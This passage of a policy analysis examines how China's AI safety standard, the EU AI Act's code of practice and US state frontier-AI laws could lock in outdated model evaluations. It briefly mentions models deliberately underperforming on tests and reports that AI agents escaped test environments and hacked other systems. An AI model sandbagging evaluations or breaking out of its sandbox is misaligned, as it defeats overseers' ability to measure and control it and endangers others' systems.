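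Two of the losses make it harder for better tests to develop. The first two versions let a provider that used a different method explain it and submit proof that it achieved the same safety effect. The 2025 standard has no such clause. Providers may still have some freedom, because most of the method is now only for reference, but they have no explicit way to show that their own method is as good.

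The technical document also warned providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the warning. The required questions still concern the content of a model's output, so they would not reveal what an AI agent does when it has tools and a goal.

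### How officials and companies use the test

The actual test can be much larger than the written one. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article reporting that the regulator asked companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check whether answers were safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline. The technical document, then five months old, recommended 2,000 and 500 respectively. Officials could therefore raise the demands at least tenfold without amending the text.

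They also seem to take the limit on refusals seriously. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report, based on information from staff at firms that help companies through the process, that the regulator restricts how many questions a model may decline during its tests. Such firms have since become a small industry and work much like test-preparation services for students, according to Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises another Wall Street Journal report.

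These firms gain from a complicated test that stays roughly the same, because they can sell what they learned from one client to the next. Large AI companies may gain as well, because they already have question banks and staff to maintain them, while a new competitor has to build or buy both. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, together with universities and state institutes. This does not prove that the companies kept the numbers in place, and technical committees elsewhere also rely on companies for expertise.

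### Is China's test locked in?

In early 2024 a state research academy developed a larger safety benchmark, with 400,000 Chinese prompts, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). More prompts would help detect rare faults, but they would not help the test measure anything outside its subject. To test for the dangers that the 2024 document mentioned, the regulator would need different methods, such as the agent tasks and safeguard tests that AI safety institutes use. Those methods could supplement the present test but not replace it, because they would not measure whether a chatbot's answers comply with Chinese content rules.

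Providers should renew the questions every month, so the questions are not locked in. Renewal also gives the test some protection against saturation, provided the new questions are harder and not just different. The list of 31 risks and the pass rates have lasted longer, but they are only about three years old. China replaced the technical document with a national standard after fourteen months and changed several other provisions in the process, which suggests that revision is fairly easy when officials want it.

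It is too early to say whether officials kept the numbers because they were satisfied with them or because changing them would have been costly. The evidence of lock-in would be clearer if the regulator publicly acknowledged that a 90 per cent average misses serious faults but kept it for the sake of companies that had already built their systems around it.

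## The European Union's AI Act: a general duty filled in by codes and standards

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to evaluate the most capable AI models but does not specify which tests to use. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes what a good evaluation involves, and European technical standards may later replace it. Unlike New York City and China, the EU wrote almost no formulas or pass rates into its rules, so any lock-in would have to come from the code, the standards or the way officials apply them.

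### The duty in Article 55

The act has one set of rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models that could cause serious harm across the EU. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide them.

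*Article 55* requires a company to evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". (This text comes from a copy of the act hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.) The demands for standardised and state-of-the-art methods can conflict. A new test may be the best available before anyone has standardised it, and better methods may exist by the time experts agree on a protocol.

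Until a harmonised standard exists, a company can follow a code of practice to show that it meets this duty. Once a standard exists, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning it is legally treated as meeting the duties the standard covers. A company can also use other methods, but it has to convince the Commission that they are adequate.

| Document | What it settles | Who can change it |
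|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | That companies must evaluate their models | The European Parliament and the Council, by amending the act |
| Threshold in Article 51 | Which models count as having systemic risk | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| Code of practice | What a good evaluation involves | The AI Office organises a revision, and companies choose whether to sign it |
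| Guidance | How to interpret the act and the code | The AI Office |
| Harmonised standard | Detailed methods, once one exists | The standards bodies revise it, and the Commission cites the new edition |

### What the code asks of an evaluation

Independent experts drafted the code over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Companies that sign its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), agree to assess risks throughout a model's development and use. This includes running light tests along the way, such as an automated test each time training passes a set amount of computation, and a full assessment before release.

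The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy with a statement from the chairs, lists four risks that every full assessment must cover. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The evaluations have to meet these conditions:

- The results are reproducible, and they are valid both within the test and as a guide to the world outside it.
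- Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of the people who might misuse it. They also reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose.
- Testers check whether the model's safeguards hold up under attack.
- The team has relevant expertise and enough access, computing power and time. The code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
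- Independent outside testers normally take part. A company may go without them if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified.

Companies choose their own tests. The code gives question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples, and requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

Each company also defines its own tiers of risk, with no common pass mark, and includes at least one tier that its model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier for models that can find flaws in small programs and a higher one for models that can break into a defended network without human help. The company explains which safeguards each tier requires, and it may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

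This flexibility gives some protection against lock-in. When a benchmark saturates, it stops being state of the art, so companies have to find something better even if nobody amends the code. The code also says that alternative methods merit wider adoption if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. China dropped a comparable clause from its own test.

But somebody has to decide when a method is out of date. Companies must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if an incident casts doubt on them. A company that has built its procedures around a test has little reason to call it outdated, so replacing it depends largely on whether the AI Office has enough staff to notice the problem. The chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also wanted a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because nobody at the office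 had that job.

### Comparison with an older model

One exemption in the code could give companies a reason to keep old benchmarks. If a new model is no riskier than an older "safe reference model", the company can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk, apart from small differences irrelevant to safety.

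A saturated benchmark would make this comparison misleading. The old and new models might both score 96 per cent on one set of cyber questions but 30 and 60 per cent on a harder set, which would mean that the new model is far more capable. The code therefore requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin. To use the harder set, however, the company has to run the old model on it as well. Reusing a benchmark for which it already has the old model's score takes less work.

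This is a mild form of the comparability problem in the American school waivers. It affects only models that the company considers no more dangerous than an earlier one, and a company can always give up the exemption and do the full assessment. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

### Who can revise the code

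The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review is due by mid-2027. The office can organise an update sooner if the technology or the risks change. It then invites the companies that signed the old version to sign the new one. Any company can refuse, or withdraw its signature.

A company that has not signed the code must explain how its own measures satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Although the code is voluntary, it therefore serves as a reference point even for companies that reject it. If a future version named a particular benchmark, companies that had not signed would probably have to explain why they had not used it.

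The chairs also recommended reviews about every two years, which would give companies some predictability. They wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews, and emergency updates to be possible in rare cases. A two-year cycle would be much too slow for a list of benchmarks but may be adequate for principles such as reproducibility.

Interpretations of the code can change faster than its text. In October 2026 the European Commission's publications office released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on one of the code's vaguer parts. It analyses what companies must do when they assign responsibility for risk to their staff, compares this with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. A similar report could explain what counts as "adequate" access for outside testers. Such checklists are easy to replace,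 though companies may come to treat them as the whole duty.

The Commission could also make the code harder to change. Article 56 allows it to approve a code through a formal decision that gives the code general validity throughout the EU. That decision has to go through a committee of national officials, and a later revision would presumably have to as well.

### The computation threshold in Article 51

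Article 51 determines which models face these duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter of the model and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about

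$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, slightly more than the threshold.

Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. If better methods let the company train an equally capable model with half the computation, the total would be $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ and the presumption would no longer apply, though the Commission could still designate the model individually. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold is also likely to cover many models that are far behind the frontier. The chairs wrote the code assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years.

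The act's drafters expected this. Recital 111 calls the number an initial threshold, and Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

In 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review", and the number was still in the act after the July amendments. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, so its survival so far is weak evidence of lock-in. A higher number would free some companies from the duties, and people can disagree about whether that would be an improvement.

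### How a standard acquires legal force

The EU has long used harmonised standards for products such as toys and machinery. Legislators state what a product must achieve, and technical committees work out how. The Commission described the process for AI in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions. It goes roughly like this:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's standards organisations. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, which have set up a joint committee of experts.
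2. The committee drafts the standard, consults the public and puts the text to a vote.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard reflects the requirements of the act.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
5. From then on, companies that follow the standard have the presumption of conformity.
6. When the standards bodies write a new edition, the Commission has to assess and cite that one too.

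The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a briefing by the Commission's scientists, stresses that a standard gives this presumption only if the Official Journal cites it. The presumption mainly shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an official doubts that the maker of a hiring tool has proper quality controls. If the maker followed the cited standard, the official has to find evidence that the controls are inadequate. Otherwise, the maker has to show that they are good enough.

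EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard for high-risk AI to complete the process. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. It covers how a company organises its work and not how to evaluate a frontier model, so the code is still the main guide to evaluation.

### The missed deadlines and the 2026 amendment

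According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission made its request in May 2023, before the act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably finish in 2026. The Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin.

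In October 2025 the two organisations adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

The EU's legislators postponed the duties as well. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for hiring software, border control and other listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machines or medical devices now start in August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

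For high-risk systems, the EU's problem so far has been a lack of agreed methods. The amendment is still relevant to lock-in because it came only two years after the act, while Congress took much longer to replace No Child Left Behind. EU legislators can evidently change the act fairly quickly when companies and governments want relief from a deadline, but an amendment that required harder tests might meet more resistance.

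### How a cited standard could lock in a weak method

EN 18286:2026 took 41 months from request to citation. Most of that time went into drafting and reaching agreement, and the step from adoption to legal effect took about three months. A revision should be quicker than a first edition, but even if it took only a year, the time horizons of AI models would grow about tenfold in that time at METR's latest doubling time.

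Suppose a future standard prescribes test A for cyber risks, and researchers then develop a better test B. A company that switches to B at once loses the presumption of conformity for that duty and has to persuade the Commission that B is adequate. A cautious company will run A, or pay to run both. Even after the standards bodies publish a new edition with test B, the presumption applies only to the old edition until the Commission cites the new one. By then, companies will have built software and trained staff around A, and some of their experts may sit on the committee that decides when to revise the standard.

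Article 55 adds to this risk because it lets companies rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard is published. The flexible code is therefore temporary, and the standard that replaces it could be harder to change. A standard for frontier models could avoid this problem by covering the same matters as the code, such as reproducibility and the testers' skill, without naming specific tests.

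Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards adapt to new technology faster than government regulation does, partly because several standards can compete and companies can adopt the best. They concede that detailed specifications go out of date more easily than general ones. Their argument about voluntary standards applies only partly to harmonised ones. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but a rival standard not cited in the Official Journal gives companies no legal benefit, so it starts at a large disadvantage.

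No European standard has yet locked in a weak AI test, so the concern that one will is based on how the system works and on experience in other fields. The rush to finish the first standards makes this a little more plausible, since a small group working to a deadline may settle for the methods it already knows. Outsiders also have difficulty following the work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

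### How companies could end up defining the duty

A duty can also be too open. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the act makes evaluation a legal obligation without fixing its technical meaning, which leaves companies to define it. They also acknowledge that the act leaves this open because detailed rules would soon be obsolete in such a fast-changing field.

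Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how a company's own definition can become the law in practice. Suppose a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier writes a document justifying its own rate. When a case reaches court, that document may be the only detailed account of what the law requires, and it may be cited in later cases.

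The essay illustrates the harm with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. A published standard for acceptable errors might have forced an earlier correction, but none existed. The essay proposes checking whether an AI rule lets a regulator judge a company against something other than the company's own choices.

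The code partly passes this check. An official can verify that outside testers took part and had enough time, and that other people can reproduce the results. But each company sets its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, and words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" leave much room for dispute. Companies must justify these choices to the AI Office, which can reject the justification. The act also allows the office to run its own evaluations, and the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

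An open duty could also lead to lock-in through precedent. If the AI Office accepts the first companies' evaluations, other companies have good reason to copy them, and the office will find it awkward to reject similar ones later. The copied tests would then become the norm even though no law or standard mentions them. They would be easier to replace than a cited standard, because the office could announce higher expectations in a guidance note.

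### The taskforce proposal of 2024

Before the code existed, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a permanent body of independent researchers to deal with both problems. The body would write evaluation standards and update them about every twelve months, or sooner after an alert. It would also approve outside testers and audit evaluations by companies and the AI Office.

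The proposal named four qualities that the standards should promote. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the model did in the test rather than an accident of the method. In one experiment that Paskov and colleagues cite, the same science benchmark gave noticeably different results over ten runs. External validity means that the result also gives some indication of how the model behaves outside the test. Paskov and colleagues criticised Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 on this ground because the tests did not account for users who cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Reproducibility means that others can repeat the evaluation with consistent results, and portability means that different organisations can easily run it on their own equipment.

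The taskforce could have joined one of two bodies that the act created, the Scientific Panel of independent experts or the Advisory Forum, which also includes industry. Paskov and colleagues acknowledged that it might not be able to match industry salaries and that the need for consensus could slow it down. They also warned that extra procedures could keep new testers out of the field and that official standards could make people feel safer than they should.

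The 2025 code requires the first three qualities almost word for word but omits portability. This is unfortunate for avoiding lock-in, since a test that runs easily on anyone's equipment is easier to adopt. By late 2026 both the panel and the forum were in operation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of recent advances in AI, including incidents and the automation of AI research, at the forum's meeting on 16 November. The forum could use such reviews to advise on when a test has become outdated, though this would be much less than the yearly rewriting proposed in 2024.

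### Proportionate evaluation

More recent work asks how much testing the EU may legally demand. In February 2026 the journal Science published *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of workshops that the AI Office organised. Several of its authors work at the office but wrote in a personal capacity. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and Mougan and colleagues apply the three parts of that principle to AI tests:

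- **Suitable.** The test gives enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to that risk, scientifically rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's abilities.
- **Necessary.** No other test is at least as informative and less of a burden.
- **Balanced.** The burden is not clearly out of proportion to the information.

They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, but one that passes may still be harmless. BountyBench is closer to the work of human security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could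 start with the cheap test and require the others only if the result suggested a higher risk.

This reasoning gives companies a legal argument against outdated tests. Mougan and colleagues note that a saturated test provides little information, so a rule that still required one could fail the suitability condition. In the American cases, a regulator could keep an old test without having to show that it was still informative.

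Proportionality can also favour the existing test, however, because the burden includes the cost of developing a new test and fitting it into a company's systems. If two tests are equally informative, but the old one costs 50,000 euros per run and the new one costs 40,000 plus 200,000 to set up, the new test becomes cheaper only after 20 runs. Until then, a company can argue that the old one is less of a burden. If the new test is more informative, the regulator has to show that the extra information justifies the cost. Mougan and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet have good methods for making that comparison.

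### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

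The first known cases concern the evaluations. In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Uuk notes that civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

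The act's definition of a general-purpose model may give the companies a defence, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion puts such tests beyond the act. But a company that signs the code also agrees to assess risks during development, and some tests use models already on sale. If the exclusion covers these incidents, the EU could penalise a company for failing to evaluate a model it sells but not for running a dangerous evaluation before release.

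A formal decision by the Commission could also settle some questions that Article 55 leaves open. The Commission would have to explain which testing practices it found inadequate, and other companies would have a strong reason to adopt whatever it accepted. The more closely the decision described one method, the more it would work like a standard, except that no committee would be in place to revise it.

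## Frontier AI laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require each frontier model company to write its own safety rules, including its choice of tests, and to publish and follow them. Like the EU's AI Act, these laws do not name a test, but they have no code of practice to supplement them. Massachusetts may go further and require outsiders to test the models.

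### What the three laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later rounds of training, so a model first trained with $0.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations and then improved with another $0.3 \times 10^{26}$ meets the definition.

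Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

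The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the use of outside evaluators. When the company releases a new model, it must summarise the results of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The act does not require it to hire any, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that none took part.

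New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to models that exceeded $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one close to California's.

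Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on 6 July 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) does not require companies to have a framework or an audit until a year later.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
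| Covered model | Over $10^{26}$ operations | The same | The same |
| Full duties | Revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Who chooses the tests | The company | The company | The company |
| Outside assessors | Company describes how it uses them | The same | The same, plus a yearly compliance audit |
| Review of definitions | Yearly recommendations from 2027 | Yearly report from 2028, with updates "if any" | Yearly report from 2029, with updates "if any" |
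| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, a company that breaks its own framework is liable to these penalties.

### A company's own test and a test named in law

Suppose a company commits in its framework to extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 per cent on a set of virology questions. If the questions leak, the company can switch to a better test by rewriting the framework. It must then publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. If the statute had named the questions and the 60 per cent threshold, the company would have to keep using them until the legislature amended the law, and would have to pay for any better test as an addition.

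This is the main argument for the disclosure approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Because companies face so few legal obstacles to switching tests, an old test in a company's framework would rarely meet the fourth condition for lock-in.

Companies could still keep using outdated tests. They must review their frameworks at least once a year, but they only have to update them "as appropriate", and a company may be slow to replace a test that its models pass. It can also use this freedom to adopt an easier test. Critics can challenge the published justification, but none of the three laws requires an official to approve the change.

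The penalties may also affect how companies write their frameworks. If a company promises twenty attempts at each task on a named set of questions, the attorney general has a clear promise to enforce. A promise of suitable testing is much safer for the company and will never go out of date, but the public learns very little from it. New York's legislators asked companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase that does not appear in the same place in California's act.

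California's early decisions will shape how it manages AI risks for years, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. These decisions include how much detail is enough, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. As in the EU, the first documents that officials accept could become the norm. The report may influence these decisions, since one of its writers now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

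The laws may fix the general form of a framework more firmly than any specific test in it. That form came from the companies. While SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that leading developers already published safety policies with levels of risk and planned safeguards. It also noted that the reports required by the bill would overlap with the "model cards" developers issued with new models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills became law when they mirrored industry practice and that the most demanding bills failed.

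All three statutes now require a large developer to describe its capability thresholds. If researchers came to think that thresholds were a poor way to manage risk, companies could add something better but would still have to describe thresholds. Similarly, American states replaced their school tests but kept the format that federal law prescribed. However, describing thresholds is much less of a burden than testing every pupil each year, and nobody has yet proposed a replacement for thresholds that informed people agree is better.

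### How California's wording spread

The three acts share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template", and many of their definitions are identical. An earlier Massachusetts bill, *Senate No. 2630*, also repeats California's definitions almost word for word. Starting from an existing text probably saves legislators time. In Illinois, a senator filed the first amendment to the bill on 11 May 2026, and both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May, the House by 110 votes to 0.

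OpenAI has endorsed the shared text as the basis for a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Much as with Arthur's increasing returns, each state that adopts the text makes it more attractive to the next, because companies already have procedures that satisfy it.

New York and Illinois did not copy California's main clause for keeping the definitions current. California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether "frontier model" still "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must consider international standards and the views of academics and industry, among other things, and then report to the legislature, which decides whether to change the definition. New York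 and Illinois require only general yearly reports that include recommended updates, "if any". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a February bill with the same name as the act that passed, would have directed a state department to review the definitions, but the act replaced this with the vaguer wording.

New York has the advantage that an office in its Department of Financial Services can issue rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting requirements (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). Without a vote in the legislature, the office could perhaps require companies to explain why they still use a saturated benchmark. It presumably could not change the $10^{26}$ threshold, because the statute sets that number.

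Copied text makes it harder to relax a rule than to tighten it. Companies usually offer a frontier model in every state, so they have to satisfy the strictest law. Suppose California raised its threshold to $10^{27}$ and the other two states kept $10^{26}$. A company whose largest model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would still need a framework, so California's change would do little for it. All three legislatures would have to act. If each had an even chance of doing so in a given session, and they decided independently, the probability would be

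$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

For a stricter rule, one state is enough, and with the same odds the probability that at least one acts is 7/8.

Legislatures do not decide fully independently, and the wish for uniform laws also discourages stricter rules. But New York and Illinois have made parts of California's text stricter. Both require a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois added the audit. So far, states have treated California's text as a minimum. The $10^{26}$ threshold is the part most likely to become locked in, but California's first review of it is not due until January 2027.

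### Compliance audits and outside evaluations

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and assesses the developer's "internal controls", a term the act does not define.

This audit covers the company's conduct rather than its models. In the virology example, the company would pass by asking all the leaked questions and applying the 60 per cent limit. The auditor could also check whether the company had carried out its yearly review, but the act does not require a judgement on whether the tests are any good. Fixed procedures are also easier to audit than changing ones, which gives a company a small reason to keep the same tests each year.

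The Massachusetts Senate wants to require evaluations of the models as well. Amendment 471, in its *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would combine a yearly audit like that of Illinois with an outside evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, assess every type of catastrophic risk and how well the models can automate AI research, and report whether they disagreed with the developer's own conclusions. The amendment does not specify any tests, so the evaluators would choose their methods and describe them in a public report. They could not depend financially on the developer, though it could pay them at market rates.

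At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete would slightly more than double in 120 days, so results would be much more current than those of a yearly test. However, the short interval would favour tests that are quick to repeat over those such as uplift trials with human volunteers, which could easily take longer than 120 days to plan and run.

Two other provisions could encourage evaluators and companies to keep familiar methods. Each company would have to update its risk report every 180 days and compare each risk level with the one in the previous report, which is easier if the tests stay the same. The company could still change a test and explain the effect, because it would be comparing risk levels rather than test scores. The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators' qualifications and could rate evaluators by "predefined criteria" such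 as the thoroughness of their methods. If evaluators were rated higher for using well-known tests, they would be slower to try new ones, but the attorney general could revise the criteria without new legislation.

The provision may never become law. The House passed its version of the underlying economic development bill in July by 148 votes to 2, with no frontier AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). A committee of both chambers has had the bill since 30 July and was still negotiating in early December. The bill will fail if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027, when the session ends.

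*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal as the most stringent set of state safeguards in the country. AI companies disagree about it. Anthropic supports it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI asked lawmakers to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight". Complying with several different regimes is a real burden, but OpenAI's argument would apply to almost any improvement that one state made before the others. If Massachusetts dropped the evaluations mainly for the sake of uniformity, that would be a sign of lock-in. The delay so far isn't such a sign, because the whole bill is stuck, including its housing reforms.

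California's legislators are debating audits too. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system. Other states have followed California so closely that its choice between a compliance audit and tests of the models could determine which one several of them require.

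### Executive Order 14409

The federal government has instead chosen a secret test with voluntary participation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. The process also sets the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision, and NIST, the parent agency of the US testing centre, has only a consulting role.

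Developers can ask the government whether a model meets the definition. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The federal threshold is easier to keep current than the states' thresholds. It is based on what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it, and officials can replace the benchmark without a vote or a public comment period. The benchmark's secrecy also keeps its questions out of training data, but it prevents most outside researchers from seeing whether the benchmark has become saturated. An outdated test could therefore stay in use without public criticism.

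Ropes & Gray (2026) argue that the order, though voluntary in form, builds significant institutions for testing models before release. If Congress later required such testing, the NSA's benchmark would be an obvious choice, because it would already have staff and a record of results. For now, a new president could revoke the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as only the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity.

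### How a federal law could change later revision

A federal statute could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In June 2026 a bipartisan discussion draft proposed a federal AI framework that would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment, usually before they introduce a bill.

The state acts already defer in part to federal rules. California's act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three acts also let a company follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if state officials have approved that rule. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it covers the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires outside audits that are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. A federal system that relied on government testers might be better than private audits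 and still fail this condition. The comparability rule for innovative school tests created a similar difficulty.

Pre-emption would solve the problem of copied text, since Congress could change the rule for the whole country with one amendment. But every change would then depend on Congress, which was eight years late in replacing No Child Left Behind. In the earlier example, there was a 1/8 chance that all three states would relax a rule and a 7/8 chance that at least one would tighten it. If Congress had a 1/5 chance of making either change, the rule would be somewhat more likely to be relaxed and much less likely to be tightened.

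States would also lose the chance to try different methods. Illinois companies will have their first audits in 2028 at the earliest, and Massachusetts may never start its evaluations. If Congress overrode both before they produced results, it would have less evidence about which works better.

If Congress copied the $10^{26}$ threshold into a statute and barred the states from setting their own, the threshold could become as hard to change as the 1975 fuel-economy procedures. If Congress instead told an agency to set the threshold and choose the methods, a revision would normally require only a new regulation.

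A time limit on pre-emption would help as well. No Child Left Behind stayed in force when Congress missed the renewal date, but temporary pre-emption would end on a fixed date and the states would regain their powers. Companies that preferred a single national rule would therefore have a reason to press Congress to revise it in time.

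## Ways to keep a required test replaceable, and the objections to them

Lawmakers who worry about locking in a poor test can wait until the science improves, or require testing now and make the first test easy to replace. The choice depends on how much harm a few years of delay could do and how hard it would be to replace the test later.

### Acting now or waiting for evidence

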